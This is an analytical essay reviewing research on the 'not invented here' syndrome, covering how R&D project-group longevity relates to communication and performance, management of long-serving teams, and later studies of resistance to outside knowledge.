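That holds for development and, more tentatively, for research. For technical service, the conclusion depends on a revised view of what these groups need. In 1979 Katz and Tushman found that communication within the group did not help technical service projects. In April 1980 Katz and Allen still named outside professionals as the contacts who mattered to these groups. In the 1982 essay, communication within the project was the most crucial channel for technical service, and it was also the channel that had declined the most. The researchers seem to have inferred these groups' needs partly from what the long-serving ones lacked.

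### Does lost talk explain the lower ratings?

The abstract of the published article, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome*, states that the decline in performance "is best accounted for" by the decline in communication. If longevity lowers performance only by reducing communication, it should make no difference to the performance ratings of groups that communicate equally. Katz and Allen checked this in two ways.

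In April, Katz and Allen used partial correlations, as they had when separating longevity from age. For the 12 development groups with at least 2.5 years together, holding organizational talk constant reduced the correlation between longevity and ratings from −0.39 to −0.20, while holding intraproject or external talk constant slightly strengthened it. For the 12 technical service groups, holding intraproject talk constant reduced the correlation from −0.44 to −0.20. Holding external talk constant reduced it only to −0.36, and holding organizational talk constant left it unchanged. They had too few research groups to run the same analysis on them.

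Both reductions are in the direction the explanation requires. But with 12 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so the link between longevity and ratings was uncertain within each type even before the adjustment. The adjustment also did not eliminate the link.

In December Katz used all fifty groups. For each type of work he predicted the ratings from the three measures of talk, then added longevity and its square to see whether the prediction improved. It improved slightly each time but never significantly, and he took this as a sign that longevity affects the ratings at least partly through talk. The last two columns below follow from his rounded correlations.

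| Type of work | Groups | Multiple correlation, talk only | With longevity added | Extra variation explained | Extra needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 12 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 5% | 40% |
| Development | 21 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 12% | 26% |
| Technical service | 17 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 17% | 36% |

Splitting the sample three ways left so few groups in each part that the test could detect only a very large effect. Longevity would have had to explain an extra 26% of the variation in ratings among the development groups, and more in the other two types. The fitted curve had explained about 8% in the laboratory as a whole. If communication had nothing to do with the effect of longevity, and all of that 8% remained, this test would almost certainly have missed it.

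The extra variation that longevity explained, 12% for development and 17% for technical service, is too weak a test to count for or against Katz's explanation. Two columns of random numbers would on average have added about 9% and 13%, so both figures could easily be noise. For the same reason, although both are larger than the 8% for the whole laboratory, they are not good evidence that communication accounted for none of the effect.

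The link between talk and ratings is also weak in places. In technical service, the three measures of talk explain about 14% of the variation in ratings, less than the roughly 19% that three columns of random numbers would explain on average with so few groups. Katz still marks intraproject talk as significant in that equation.

Even a strong correlation between communication and performance would not show which causes the other. Katz and Tushman write that high performance may also increase communication, and that most likely the effect runs both ways. A project that is going well has more to show marketing and to discuss at conferences than one that is stuck. Katz concedes the point in a footnote and relies on earlier longitudinal research, reviewed in a 1977 book by Allen, which found that communication improves technical performance. That research makes his reading more plausible, but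 it does not show that reduced communication held back these ten groups.

### Explanations for the quiet

In the three 1980 papers and the 1982 essay, Katz and Allen give several reasons why a stable group might talk less. Some concern the outside world and others the group itself, and they do not all lead to the same predictions.

One explanation is that people avoid uncertainty. Unpredictable work is stressful, so a group that stays together builds routines and comes to rely on them. Information from outside may show that a routine is out of date, so members become less eager to hear it and gradually lose contact with the people who might bring it. Katz uses this to explain why groups that had stayed together talked less with some sources but not others. He argues that groups avoid the sources whose questions are hardest to answer, and that a colleague down the hall is less threatening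 than a marketing manager. He may be right, but nobody asked the engineers whom they found threatening. Suppliers can also bring unwelcome news, yet the groups did not differ in how much they talked with them.

Settled roles could reduce talk within the group. As members work together, each takes over a part of the problem and learns what the others know and what to expect from them, so they have less reason to ask. The group then loses access to some of its own expertise, because the person who could solve a problem never hears about it. Katz added this explanation after seeing the result. It fits the low figure for the longest-serving groups, but roles presumably settle gradually, and intraproject talk rose until it peaked in the band just before the five-year line. Settled roles would therefore have to reduce talk late and suddenly.

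Less talk within a group is not always a loss, either. Katz notes that people who think alike communicate more efficiently. Two engineers who have worked on the same problem for eight years may settle in a sentence what used to take them an afternoon. Katz believes the loss of creativity outweighs this advantage, but the logs record only the number of conversations, not their results.

Selective exposure is the tendency to talk to people who already agree with you. As a group develops its own view of its problem over the years, fewer outsiders share that view. Talking to them becomes less pleasant, so members do it less often and hear fewer objections. Their common experiences also lead members to share beliefs, which makes outsiders seem more different. Katz describes a vicious circle in which isolated members grow more alike and so become more isolated. He cites a 1961 study by Burke and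 Bennis, who followed groups over time and found that their members increasingly agreed with one another, but nobody measured agreement in the fifty project groups.

Commitment to past choices concerns how a group responds to outside ideas. Early on, the members choose one of several approaches and then have to justify it to managers and to each other, and each defence ties them to it more closely. An option they rejected in the first year may have become practical by the sixth, but reopening the question would mean admitting that the work since then was misdirected. Katz cites an experiment by Staw and Ross, published in 1978, in which people who felt responsible for a strategy held to it despite bad news. This explanation does not require any drop in conversation, because a group could talk to outsiders every week and still reject everything they suggest.

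Belittling competitors is the not-invented-here attitude itself. A group that thinks little of outsiders has no reason to talk to them. Katz extends the attitude to marketing and manufacturing because they are often in conflict with R&D. It would then explain both of the outside channels in which communication was lower. But it is hard to see why communication with the laboratory's other departments would be unaffected, since they compete with the group for the same budget.

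The drop in communication within projects is the main difficulty for all the explanations based on a group's view of outsiders. A group that believes it has a monopoly of knowledge, or prefers like-minded company, should talk among itself at least as much as before. Katz and Allen predicted this, but the prediction failed. Of the explanations so far, only the settled-roles explanation directly predicts less talk inside the group, and it does not involve contempt for outsiders.

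Katz reports that scores on the six channels were almost unrelated across the fifty groups, with a significant correlation only between departmental and laboratory talk. This suggests that groups withdraw from different channels for different reasons. If a single attitude were responsible, groups that talked little with outside professionals should also have talked little with marketing, and by and large they did not.

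Long-serving groups may also have had less to discuss. Katz and Allen suggest that complacent engineers do less problem-solving and so have fewer reasons to consult one another. A project near completion would show the same drop in communication without anyone being complacent. Separating problem-solving from administrative talk would have helped to check this, since a project that is winding down should lose more of its problem-solving talk. The engineers had labelled their conversations this way for the 1979 paper, but none of the papers on longevity reports the split.

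All of these explanations end in an observed fact: long-serving groups logged fewer conversations on certain channels. The study did not measure any of the steps before it (the discomfort with new information, the settling of roles, the agreement, the defensiveness and the low opinion of outsiders), which are inferred from other research or from general knowledge of groups.

### Socialization, innovation and stabilization

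Katz places these explanations within a broader theory of how people respond to staying in one job. He divides their time in the job into three stages, and their concerns differ in each.

During *socialization*, newcomers want to understand the job and to be accepted. They work out what their supervisor expects, which behaviour the group rewards and how to prove themselves useful. Katz says this stage lasts from a month or two to a year or more, with engineers and scientists at the longer end. Veterans who move to a new group go through it again, because the colleagues and tasks are new to them.

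In the *innovation* stage, people feel secure enough to concentrate on the work. They look for challenging assignments, try to extend their skills and want to influence what happens around them. Katz regards this as the productive stage, and he advises managers on how to keep people in it.

*Stabilization* sets in slowly as the work becomes familiar. People protect their routines, autonomy and resources, and respond less to the challenges in the job and more to pay, holidays and pleasant colleagues. Katz writes that they are typically very satisfied, because they have come to want what they already have, so a staff satisfaction survey would probably not reveal the problem. He also claims that those who most want a challenge at the start reach this stage soonest, since they master the job faster and tire of it earlier. New opportunities to develop can postpone stabilization indefinitely.

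The stages match the overall pattern in the data, with communication low in new groups, high in middle-aged ones and low again in old ones. The newest groups fit less well. In Katz's account, newcomers depend on colleagues to explain what is going on, so they should talk a lot within the group, but the newest groups had the lowest intraproject scores. One possible reason is that a group in which almost everyone is new has few people who can explain things.

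The larger problem is that the theory describes individuals. If engineers pass from innovation into stabilization as their own years on a project add up, those with long tenure should talk less than those with short tenure, whatever group they are in, and Katz found no such trend. He argues that colleagues can hold an engineer back from stabilization or push him into it, so what matters is how long the group as a whole has been together. This reconciles the theory with the data, but it moves the explanation from the job, on which the three stages were based, to the group.

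## Seventy-one groups in ten companies: long-serving teams that still did well

In the laboratory that Katz and Allen studied, managers rated all ten of the longest-serving groups average or below, so there were no successful ones to learn from. In *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses*, Katz (1983) used a larger survey to examine whether any groups perform well after five or more years together and, if so, which features of their work and their managers are associated with success.

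### The survey

More than 2,000 engineers and scientists from 185 teams filled in a questionnaire in their own time and posted it back. Response rates at the ten organisations ranged from 82% to 96%. Katz analysed only the 71 teams in which everyone reported directly to the same project manager. He left out the other 114, whose members had two bosses or answered to different supervisors, because he wanted each group's answers about its manager to describe one person.

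Katz calls the ten organisations large American corporations, which seems to fit only half of them. *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix* (Katz and Allen, 1981), which almost certainly draws on the same survey, lists two government laboratories, three non-profit bodies funded mostly by government agencies, and five private firms (two in aerospace, two in electronics and one in consumer goods). The fifty groups had worked on things like fibres and urethane, so the seventy-one appear to be a separate sample.

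| | The fifty groups | The seventy-one groups |
|---|---|---|
| Where | One corporate laboratory | Ten organisations |
| Average longevity | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| Highest longevity | Almost 13 years | Almost 20 years |
| Groups averaging five years or more | 10 (20%) | 25 (35%) |
| Managers' rating scale | Seven points, very low to very high | Five points, relative to what the manager expected |
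| Ratings of the long-serving groups | None above average | Many as high as in younger groups |

Of the 71 groups, 22 had low longevity (under 1.5 years), 24 had moderate longevity and 25 were long-serving. Katz reports that many of the long-serving groups were just as effective as the others, and that the range of scores was very similar in all three bands.

The range for each band depends only on its best and worst groups, and Katz's text gives no average ratings for the bands. His finding is good evidence that some long-serving groups succeed, but weaker evidence that a typical one does as well as a typical younger group. He does not discuss why the result differs from the earlier one, and in his introduction he still calls the rise and fall of performance with longevity "well documented".

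### Why the two studies disagree

Chance is unlikely to explain the first laboratory's result. If long-serving groups had an even chance of beating the average, all ten would fail to do so about once in a thousand times. Either that laboratory was unusual, the two studies measured different things, or both.

One company's staffing habits might have shaped the first result, as Katz and Allen had warned. If so, the decline in the first laboratory was real but specific to that company. A survey of ten organisations would mix several sets of habits.

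The change of rating scale is the more awkward difference. In the survey, four or five managers per project, all at least one level above the project manager, rated the team's performance as above, at or below what they expected. Managers at the same site agreed well, with reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.93.

But a manager who has watched a team slow down for three years will expect less of it, so the team can meet expectations while doing worse than a newer one. The bias could also go the other way if managers expect the most from experienced people.

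Pooling the sites could also hide a real effect of longevity, because each laboratory's managers judge their teams against their own expectations. Suppose the groups in one laboratory average two years together, those in another average eight, and the older groups are much worse. Scores in both laboratories would still centre on the middle of the scale, so longevity would look harmless in the combined data. Comparing groups only with others at the same site would not recover the difference either, since all the old groups are in one place. Katz does not describe any adjustment for site.

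These objections explain why average ratings might converge, but they explain individual successes less well, because a team that beats expectations after seven years together has impressed managers who know it well.

Excluding teams with two bosses probably does not explain the difference. If such teams do hold up better over time, as Katz and Allen had speculated, the exclusion removed the groups most likely to keep performing well. Katz had also seen long-lived groups do well before he narrowed the sample. In his essay for managers, he counted about fifty groups with longevity above five years among more than 200 groups in twelve organisations, and reported that managers had rated many of them highly.

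Allen, one of the two researchers who had made the decline famous, also came to doubt it, to judge by the title of a later MIT working paper. *Project team aging: a failure to replicate* (Allen, 1987) appeared five years after the journal articles.

### Challenging work and active managers

Katz found good and bad groups in every band of longevity, so he could examine what separated them. He measured two sets of variables by questionnaire and averaged the answers over each group.

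For one set of questions, about the work itself, Katz adapted the Job Diagnostic Survey, a standard questionnaire by the organisational psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham. It covers matters such as autonomy (how much freedom people have in doing the job) and skill variety (how many different skills the job calls for). Katz added questions on how much creative thought the technical solutions required, and split the question of whether the work mattered into separate questions about its importance to the organisation, the profession and society.

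The other set described the project manager, on thirteen dimensions in four families:

- Analytical: technical competence, and skill at generating and reviewing ideas.
- Informational: passing on important information, useful contacts inside the organisation, and contacts with professionals outside it.
- Decisional: handling conflicts, obtaining resources and monitoring progress.
- Motivational: giving recognition, emphasising high standards, assigning challenging tasks, setting goals and giving feedback.

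Katz expected challenging work to help young groups more than old ones, because people in the last of his three stages of a job have settled into routines and would no longer respond to it. He expected managers to matter more in old groups. He borrowed the idea of "substitutes for leadership" from Steven Kerr, who argued that a leader matters to the extent that he supplies something the job lacks. An engineer absorbed in a hard problem needs little pushing, but one who has lost interest needs it from the manager.

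To test this, Katz used moderated regression, which checks whether the effect of one thing depends on the level of another. In its simplest form the equation is

rating = a + bC + cL + d(C × L),

where C is how challenging the members find their work, L is group longevity, and a, b, c and d are numbers chosen to fit the data. One extra point of challenge changes the predicted rating by b + dL. With invented values of b = 0.5 and d = −0.1, it adds 0.4 at one year together, nothing at five years, and takes away 0.3 at eight. If adding the product term improves the fit by more than chance would, the effect of challenge depends on longevity.

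Across all 71 groups, challenging work had no significant relationship with performance. For almost every task characteristic, however, the product term improved the prediction significantly. In groups with less than five years together, more challenging work went with better ratings. In the older groups that relationship disappeared, and for autonomy and skill variety it turned significantly negative. (Katz's discussion section goes further and describes most of the relationships in old groups as "highly negative", which is stronger than his own results section.)

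Managers showed the opposite pattern, with almost all managerial functions significantly related to performance only in the long-serving groups. Goal setting was the exception, associated with good ratings at every level of longevity. Among long-serving groups, the better teams also had managers who dealt with conflict, monitored progress and insisted on performance.

The evidence that managers matter in old groups is stronger than the evidence that they matter more there than in younger ones. Each band has about two dozen groups, so a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. A function could correlate at 0.45 in old groups and 0.35 in younger ones, and only the first would count as significant, despite the small difference. The correlations in two bands of this size would have to be about as far apart as 0 and 0.54 to differ significantly. Katz writes that most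 of the correlations in old groups were significantly greater than those in the other bands, but his moderated regressions support a clear change for "at least four" of the thirteen functions. Chance would usually produce fewer than four if the functions were independent, but they probably are not, since people who like their manager tend to rate him well on everything.

Katz thinks the negative result for autonomy arises because members of old groups have stopped noticing the demanding side of their work. Another possible explanation is that old groups with autonomy drift towards problems they enjoy instead of the work their superiors expect. Ratings made against those expectations would then be much lower, however good the work was.

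### Do good teams simply rate their managers well?

The team's members described the manager and more senior people rated the team, so no one person's mood affects both measures. However, the team's success could still have led members to describe the manager favourably. Members of a successful project may credit the manager for it. Success also brings resources and reduces quarrels, which would make any manager look good at obtaining resources and handling conflict.

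Two of Katz's findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. If success simply made people generous, the relationships should have appeared in groups of every age, yet most appeared only in old groups. Members of successful old groups should also have described their work as more challenging, and they did not. Close monitoring is hard to explain this way too, because managers presumably watch a project more closely when it is in trouble, which would link it with poor ratings.

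A weaker form of the suspicion remains. Members of an old team have had years to learn what senior managers think of them and to decide who deserves the credit or blame, while members of a new team may not yet know how they are regarded. Senior managers also get much of their information about a project from its manager, so a project manager who sets clear goals and reports progress against them could raise the team's rating without improving its work.

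The survey makes active management a plausible reason why some old groups did well, but it does not show how much of the difference it explains. A study that followed the same old teams through a change of manager would settle much of this. Katz comes close to proposing one when he suggests that a group might need a different manager as it moves between stages, if the existing manager cannot change his behaviour.

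The 1983 paper also leaves a gap on not-invented-here syndrome. Long-serving groups in the first laboratory had talked less with outsiders, but Katz reports no measure of members' conversations in the survey, so we can't tell whether its successful old groups had kept talking. The closest measure is the members' view of the manager's own contacts, which Katz does not single out among the functions that mattered most.

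### Teams with two bosses

About half the teams in the survey used a matrix structure, in which some engineers reported to both a project manager and a functional manager (the head of a specialist department). The project manager is responsible for schedule and budget and wants the product finished, while the functional manager is responsible for technical quality and wants the product to use the best current technology. Katz and Allen argue that, left alone, the specialists would never stop improving a design and the project managers would ship it too soon. They expected projects to do best when the two managers had equal influence.

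Katz and Allen analysed 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members reported to both a project manager and a functional manager, though they had complete data on only 66 to 92 projects for any one question. Members rated the two managers' relative influence on a scale from 1 (the project manager dominated) to 7 (the functional manager dominated). Katz and Allen averaged the answers for each project and called influence balanced if the average fell between 3.5 and 4.5.

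In practice, project and functional managers seldom had equal influence. Project managers controlled the details of the work in more than half the projects, and functional managers controlled pay and promotion in almost 80%. Members saw the two as equally influential in the wider organisation in only 13% of cases.

As predicted, projects were rated highest when the two managers shared influence over matters inside the project (the work, pay and staffing taken together), although control of staffing made no difference by itself. The prediction failed for influence in the wider organisation, where projects did best when the project manager was the more powerful of the two and worst when the managers were evenly matched. Katz and Allen suggest that engineers need to know which of their bosses can get things done. Members also saw the more powerful manager as better connected and better at obtaining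 resources and resolving conflicts between groups.

A successful project might make its manager powerful, so Katz and Allen looked separately at projects whose manager had been there for less than two years, which they reasoned was too short to build a reputation on that project. Projects with a dominant project manager still scored highest, averaging 3.56 on the five-point scale, against 3.22 where the functional manager dominated and 3.07 where neither did.

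This check is sensible but incomplete, because a manager can arrive with a reputation from earlier work, and companies may give their most promising projects to people who have one. The statistics are also weaker than Katz and Allen claim. They report an F of 2.61 with 60 degrees of freedom for the effect of organisational influence and call it significant at the 5% level. With three categories of influence, that level requires an F of about 3.15, and 2.61 corresponds to a probability of about 8%.

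Katz and Allen divided the projects by how long the manager had been on the project, not how long the members had. A manager who arrived last year may be running a team that has been together for a decade. The study therefore does not show whether a link to a specialist department keeps a long-serving team up to date.

### Who should hold influence in a team over five years old

The advice on long-serving teams comes from Katz's 1982 essay. In early results from twelve organisations, engineers in successful long-serving groups rated their supervisors higher on handling conflict, obtaining resources, setting goals and monitoring progress. These supervisors were "not very participative", meaning they shared few decisions with the team. The most participative managers did significantly worse with long-serving groups.

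Katz drew three recommendations from this. Companies should pay more attention to who manages a long-serving group, since its members respond more to their supervision than to the content of their work. The manager should direct and control more and consult less, because consultation will make the members happier without making them more productive. The company should give the manager wide authority over the project, but he should stay "tight-fisted" with his subordinates.

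The recommendations are compatible with the finding that two managers should share influence inside a matrix project, because that finding concerns how two bosses divide power between them, while the essay concerns how much power either should give the team. But the essay rests on preliminary analysis, and the 1983 paper did not confirm the essay's central claim, since participation is not among the thirteen functions. The paper's closest support for the claim is the negative relationship between autonomy and performance in old groups. The advice also carries a risk, because if an old group's trouble is that it is closed to new ideas, a directive manager helps only if he is open to them himself. Katz asks that he be "very responsive" to the challenges of the work but does not say how a company would ensure this.

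The 2007 lecture slides for an MIT management course, published on MIT OpenCourseWare, include a chart of teams with a mean tenure above five years. It compares how much influence the project manager and the team members had over project goals in high- and low-performing teams. The slide gives no source or number of teams. The same chart appears in the 2003 slides, also on MIT OpenCourseWare, where the only reference listed is Katz and Allen's 1982 article on the fifty groups.

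That article is an unlikely source, because it had no high-performing old teams to put on a chart. The larger survey is a better candidate, but neither paper from it reports this comparison. The 1981 paper compares one manager's influence with another's, and the 1983 paper examines whether the manager sets goals, not how much say the members had. Because the chart can't be traced to a study, it adds no evidence to the essay's preliminary result.

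## Do people reject ideas because they come from outside?

Katz and Allen did not ask their engineers about their views of outsiders. Researchers who have since studied these views more directly disagree about whether people usually resist or favor outside ideas. Some find firms resisting knowledge from their competitors, while others find managers who prefer a competitor's idea to one from inside their own firm.

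### Defining and measuring the attitude

Antons and Piller (2015) review the field in *Opening the black box of "not invented here"* and treat the syndrome as an attitude that biases decisions. Antons, Declerck, Piller and two colleagues (2017) give a full definition in *Assessing the not-invented-here syndrome*. They define it as a negative attitude towards knowledge that has to cross a disciplinary, spatial or organisational boundary, which leads people to reject the knowledge or use it poorly.

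Ideas can come from outside a person's discipline, location or organisation. A chemist who discounts a physicist's suggestion is rejecting knowledge from another discipline, even if they share an office. A laboratory in Ohio that discounts work from the same company's laboratory in Texas is rejecting knowledge from another location. Only organisational boundaries involve another firm or university.

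Hannen, Antons and colleagues (2019), in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation*, go further and call the syndrome a persistent decision-making error. Engineers who have tried a supplier's designs and found them poor also have a negative attitude, but a justified one. To call a rejection an error, a researcher has to show that the rejected knowledge was worth using.

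Few researchers had measured the syndrome. Antons and Piller counted about 700 scholarly papers that discuss it, according to *Dilemmas in Not Invented Here Syndrome*, a student paper by Chanamolu, Hanayneh and colleagues (2017). But in *Not Invented Here?*, the economists Agrawal, Cockburn and Rosell (2009) had found surprisingly little quantitative evidence of how common the syndrome is or how much it matters. They could cite only a handful of surveys of managers.

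Antons and colleagues developed two kinds of scale to fill the gap, in four studies with 1,238 participants. An explicit scale asks people directly, usually by having them rate their agreement with a series of statements. Its weakness is that anyone who works in R&D knows that open-mindedness is the right answer. An implicit scale infers the attitude from responses that people can't easily control, such as how quickly they pair one idea with another. The scales alone don't show how widespread the attitude is, or whether it grows as a group stays together. But researchers could now give both to project groups of different longevity and test the step that Katz and Allen had to infer.

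Hannen and colleagues surveyed 565 R&D projects and linked the not-invented-here attitude to lower project success, because teams that held it absorbed less outside knowledge. Failure could also cause the attitude, since a team whose project failed after it bought in an outside component may well think less of such components afterwards.

### Two companies that changed their minds

Menon and Pfeffer (2003), in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge*, argue that managers are often biased toward outside ideas. They observe that American managers ignored many of W. Edwards Deming's ideas about quality until Japanese companies had embraced them, and that managers often trust consultants over their own staff even when both recommend the same thing. Their main evidence comes from two companies that changed their opinion of some knowledge when it moved into or out of the company.

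Fresh Choice was a chain of 51 salad-buffet restaurants in California, Texas and Washington. Zoopa was a rival with four restaurants, whose founders got the idea for it while sitting in a Fresh Choice. When Fresh Choice ran into financial trouble in the mid-1990s, its managers turned to Zoopa for ideas. They experimented with roasted chicken and pizza, opened a restaurant with Zoopa's warm colours and open kitchen, and borrowed much of its programme for hiring and training staff. Fresh Choice bought Zoopa in 1997, and its director of strategic planning told the board that one reason was Zoopa's intellectual capital.

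Menon and Pfeffer had begun their interviews three months before the merger to study knowledge transfer in general, and had not expected the change in attitude that followed. Executives who had called Zoopa's people bright and creative now described one of its managers as burnt out and complained about the quality of its operations. They concentrated on cutting Zoopa's costs and showed little interest in its service or recipes. Within three months of the purchase, all three general managers who had come with Zoopa were gone.

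At Xerox, managers favoured an outside firm's service over a similar one developed inside the company. In the mid-1990s scientists at PARC, the company's research centre in Palo Alto, began building Documents.com, a web service that would charge customers by the click for printing, summarising or translating documents. Executives called it an "ugly baby" and had stopped funding it by 1999. Around the same time an outside firm, Impresse, was offering something similar, and Xerox sent two managers to assess it as a possible partner or acquisition. They described Impresse as focused, sophisticated and elegant.

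Each case helps answer an objection to the other. Fresh Choice might have lost interest in Zoopa because it had nothing left to learn, but Xerox grew more interested over time. The upheaval of a merger could also have soured people at Fresh Choice, but Xerox had no merger.

But neither case shows that the managers judged the ideas wrongly. After the purchase, Fresh Choice's president complained that Zoopa had high food costs and wasted a lot, problems nobody could have seen from the dining room. The company may have overrated Zoopa at first and then corrected itself. At Xerox, the market had changed along with the source of the idea. By 1999 investors were backing Impresse, and PARC's chief scientist conceded that three years earlier "it was not clear if it was the right idea". He had also suggested Documents.com to Menon and Pfeffer when they asked for a case to study, so they did not choose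 it at random.

The Xerox case also depends on where one draws the boundary. Menon and Pfeffer count Documents.com as inside knowledge because Xerox owned it. But the executives who made the funding decisions worked in Rochester, New York, across the country from PARC, and many of their colleagues sold machines while PARC wrote software. By the definition Antons and colleagues use, the project had to cross a spatial and arguably a disciplinary boundary, so turning it down could be a case of not-invented-here syndrome. The same applies to project groups, whose members already see the group next door as outside.

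### What a manager gains by copying a competitor

One of the two main reasons Menon and Pfeffer give for managers preferring competitors' ideas to colleagues' is that colleagues compete with each other for promotion, pay and status. A manager who adopts a colleague's idea strengthens a direct rival, while one who adopts a competitor's idea looks alert. Managers can also ignore a colleague until the threat goes away, but they can't do that with a competitor that has customers.

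The other reason people prefer outside knowledge is that they see inside knowledge close up. They know about the failed drafts and the missing log-in screen, while a competitor's product reaches them finished. Knowledge that is hard to get also seems rarer, and people who have worked to get it want to believe the effort was worthwhile. A Xerox executive, comparing Impresse's people with PARC's familiar scientists, said, "you choose the people you know less about."

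To test the first reason, Menon and Pfeffer asked 110 MBA students to imagine running a hotel chain and evaluating two of its managers, who had performed about equally well. One had introduced services copied from another hotel in the chain, and the other had introduced services copied from a chief competitor. The students rated both managers on seven-point scales and awarded each a bonus of up to $100.

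| | Copied from within the chain | Copied from a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Creativity | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Competence | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Status gained | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Likelihood of promotion | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Bonus | $42.31 | $57.10 |

The manager who copied a competitor received a 35% larger bonus for about the same performance. All six differences are far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. If real companies reward people this way, looking outside for ideas makes sense for a manager's career, even if it harms the company.

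The students may have had better reasons than snobbery, however. Copying a competitor probably takes more effort than phoning another branch, and matching its service gives guests one less reason to go there. Each student also rated both managers side by side, which encourages a comparison that an employer reviewing one manager at a time might not make. And the students were judging the people who borrowed the ideas, so the result doesn't show how people judge the ideas themselves.

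A second survey, of 42 mid-career managers, is less convincing. On a five-point scale, they rated learning from outsiders as more important to their organisation's success than learning between colleagues (4.3 against 3.9). But one of the three items about outsiders was learning from customers, who are not rivals, and hardly any manager would call that unimportant.

Menon, Thompson and Choi (2006), in *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, came closer to testing how people react to an idea by comparing responses to good ideas from rivals in the same organisation and from rivals at a competitor. The more threatening people found an internal rival, the more they avoided that rival's knowledge, whereas they pursued the knowledge of the external rivals who threatened them most. In a second study, participants expected to lose personal status by using an internal rival's idea, and valued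 the idea less as a result.

According to Chicago Booth's *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge*, a summary from Menon's business school, the participants were MBA students who wrote about their own rivals and said how much time and money they would spend on learning from them. In the last study, a few sentences about a quality they valued in themselves made them less defensive towards internal rivals, but also less eager to seek ideas from outsiders. This is the best evidence that threat is a cause, because the researchers supplied the reassurance rather than just observing who felt secure. Still, the students risked nothing by dividing an imaginary budget, and the effect of a few sentences may not last.

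These experiments are more consistent with the syndrome than Menon and Pfeffer's title suggests. People who felt little threat from external rivals were the least interested in learning from them, and a group that thinks its competitors are hopelessly far behind feels no threat from them. Perceived threat may therefore lead managers at a struggling restaurant chain to study their rivals, while its absence may lead a complacent project group to ignore its own. This is an inference, since nobody has run the experiment on project groups, but it would explain how both biases can exist.

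### Which outsiders do firms resist?

*In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome*, a 2011 working paper by Hussinger and Wastyn, used survey data from 905 German manufacturing firms. Hussinger and Wastyn expected more resistance to knowledge from competitors than from customers, suppliers or universities. They based this on social identity theory, which holds that people draw some of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. Comparison with another group hurts most when that group is similar, and a competitor's engineers do the same work as the firm's own.

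Of the 905 firms in the survey, 90 reported that internal resistance had delayed, cancelled or prevented innovation projects between 2000 and 2002. For a new product or process, 617 had used outside knowledge, including 218 that had used knowledge from competitors. Overall, firms that used outside knowledge were not significantly more likely than the rest to report resistance. When Hussinger and Wastyn separated the sources, only knowledge from competitors was significantly linked to resistance, a link they put at 35%.

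The 35% figure is hard to interpret. If it meant 35 percentage points, nearly 80 of the 90 firms with resistance would have to be among the 218 that learned from competitors. A link that strong should also have appeared in the comparison between all firms that used outside knowledge and those that did not, but that comparison showed no link. If it meant a relative increase of 35%, the rate would rise from about 9% to about 12%, a difference of only about seven firms. Without adjustment, a gap that small would not be statistically significant, though Hussinger and Wastyn did adjust for firm size, patents, industry and other factors. There is therefore better evidence that a link exists than for how large it is.

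The firms also reported resistance to innovation projects in general, not specifically to outside ideas. Staff may have resisted a project because it threatened their jobs or meant copying a product they thought poor. Resistance to the company's own inventions would also count. The 90 firms' reports are therefore at best a rough guide to how often people reject knowledge because of where it came from.

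Hussinger and Wastyn report that the link between competitors' knowledge and resistance was strongest in the most successful third of firms, measured by return on sales. They argue that people identify more closely with a successful company and defend it more readily. This fits the idea that confidence makes a group less open to outsiders, although a profitable firm may just need its competitors' methods less.

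Competitors' ideas met resistance in the German study and admiration in Menon and Pfeffer's, but the two studies may concern different people. Menon and Pfeffer mostly describe managers, who choose which ideas to bring in and may get the credit. The resistance in Germany came from somewhere inside the firm, perhaps from the engineers who had to put their own designs aside. A manager could therefore admire a rival's process, try to introduce it, and meet the kind of resistance that Hussinger and Wastyn counted.

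### Inventors in company towns

Agrawal and colleagues looked for the syndrome in patents. Each patent cites earlier inventions, so a firm that keeps citing its own patents may be ignoring everyone else's. They recognised that self-citation can also have innocent causes. A firm that does most of the work in a narrow field has little else to cite, and inventors find it easier to learn about a colleague's work than a stranger's.

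They compared the 72 most inventive metropolitan areas in the United States and Canada, classifying 12 as company towns, where one large firm dominated and inventors worked in a narrow range of technologies. These included Kodak's Rochester, Caterpillar's Peoria and General Electric's Albany. They expected an insular culture to be strongest in company towns, because inventors there would rarely meet anyone from another firm.

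They then paired patents granted in company towns between 1985 and 1995 with patents from elsewhere. Paired patents had the same application year and at least the same broad technology class, and they came from laboratories of similar size. In large laboratories (at least 400 patents over the period), company-town inventors made 28% of their citations to their own firm's patents, against 22% for the matched inventors. These inventors also returned more often to inventions they had cited before. Inventions new to the laboratory made up 79% of their citations, against 83% elsewhere.

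Small laboratories in the same towns did not show this pattern, and were slightly less likely to cite themselves than small laboratories elsewhere. Distance from other firms cannot be the whole explanation, because the small laboratories in these towns were just as far from other firms.

The size threshold is crude, though. It puts a laboratory with 450 patents in the same class as one with several thousand, and the larger one has far more of its own work to cite. Agrawal and colleagues addressed this with a statistical model that accounts for the number of patents available to cite. In that model, the odds of self-citation were more than three times higher in company towns, compared with about 1.4 times in the matched figures. The two calculations use slightly different baselines, but the gap is wide enough to leave the size of the effect uncertain. Patent examiners also add some citations,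 so the lists do not record only what inventors had in mind.

The inventions seem to have suffered little. Later patents cited the work of large company-town laboratories less than that of their counterparts elsewhere, but Agrawal and colleagues call the difference modest. A larger share of those citations came from the inventing firm, and company-town inventions from both large and small laboratories had influence over a smaller area. The researchers found no basis for saying that these inventions contributed less to welfare or to the firms' productivity. A company that builds on its own patents may be extending a good line of work.

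It is also uncertain whether the syndrome explains the self-citation. As with the fifty groups, nobody measured the inventors' attitudes, and here nobody measured how long they had worked together either.

### When a group is right to ignore outsiders

A group can reject nearly every outside idea without being biased. Suppose a project team hears of 100 outside ideas a year, checking one properly takes two days, and a good one saves thirty days of work. Checking them all saves time overall only if more than one idea in fifteen is good (2/30). If the team expects three good ideas in the hundred, checking all 100 would take 200 days and save 90. It would do better to ignore them all, even though it would miss the three good ones.

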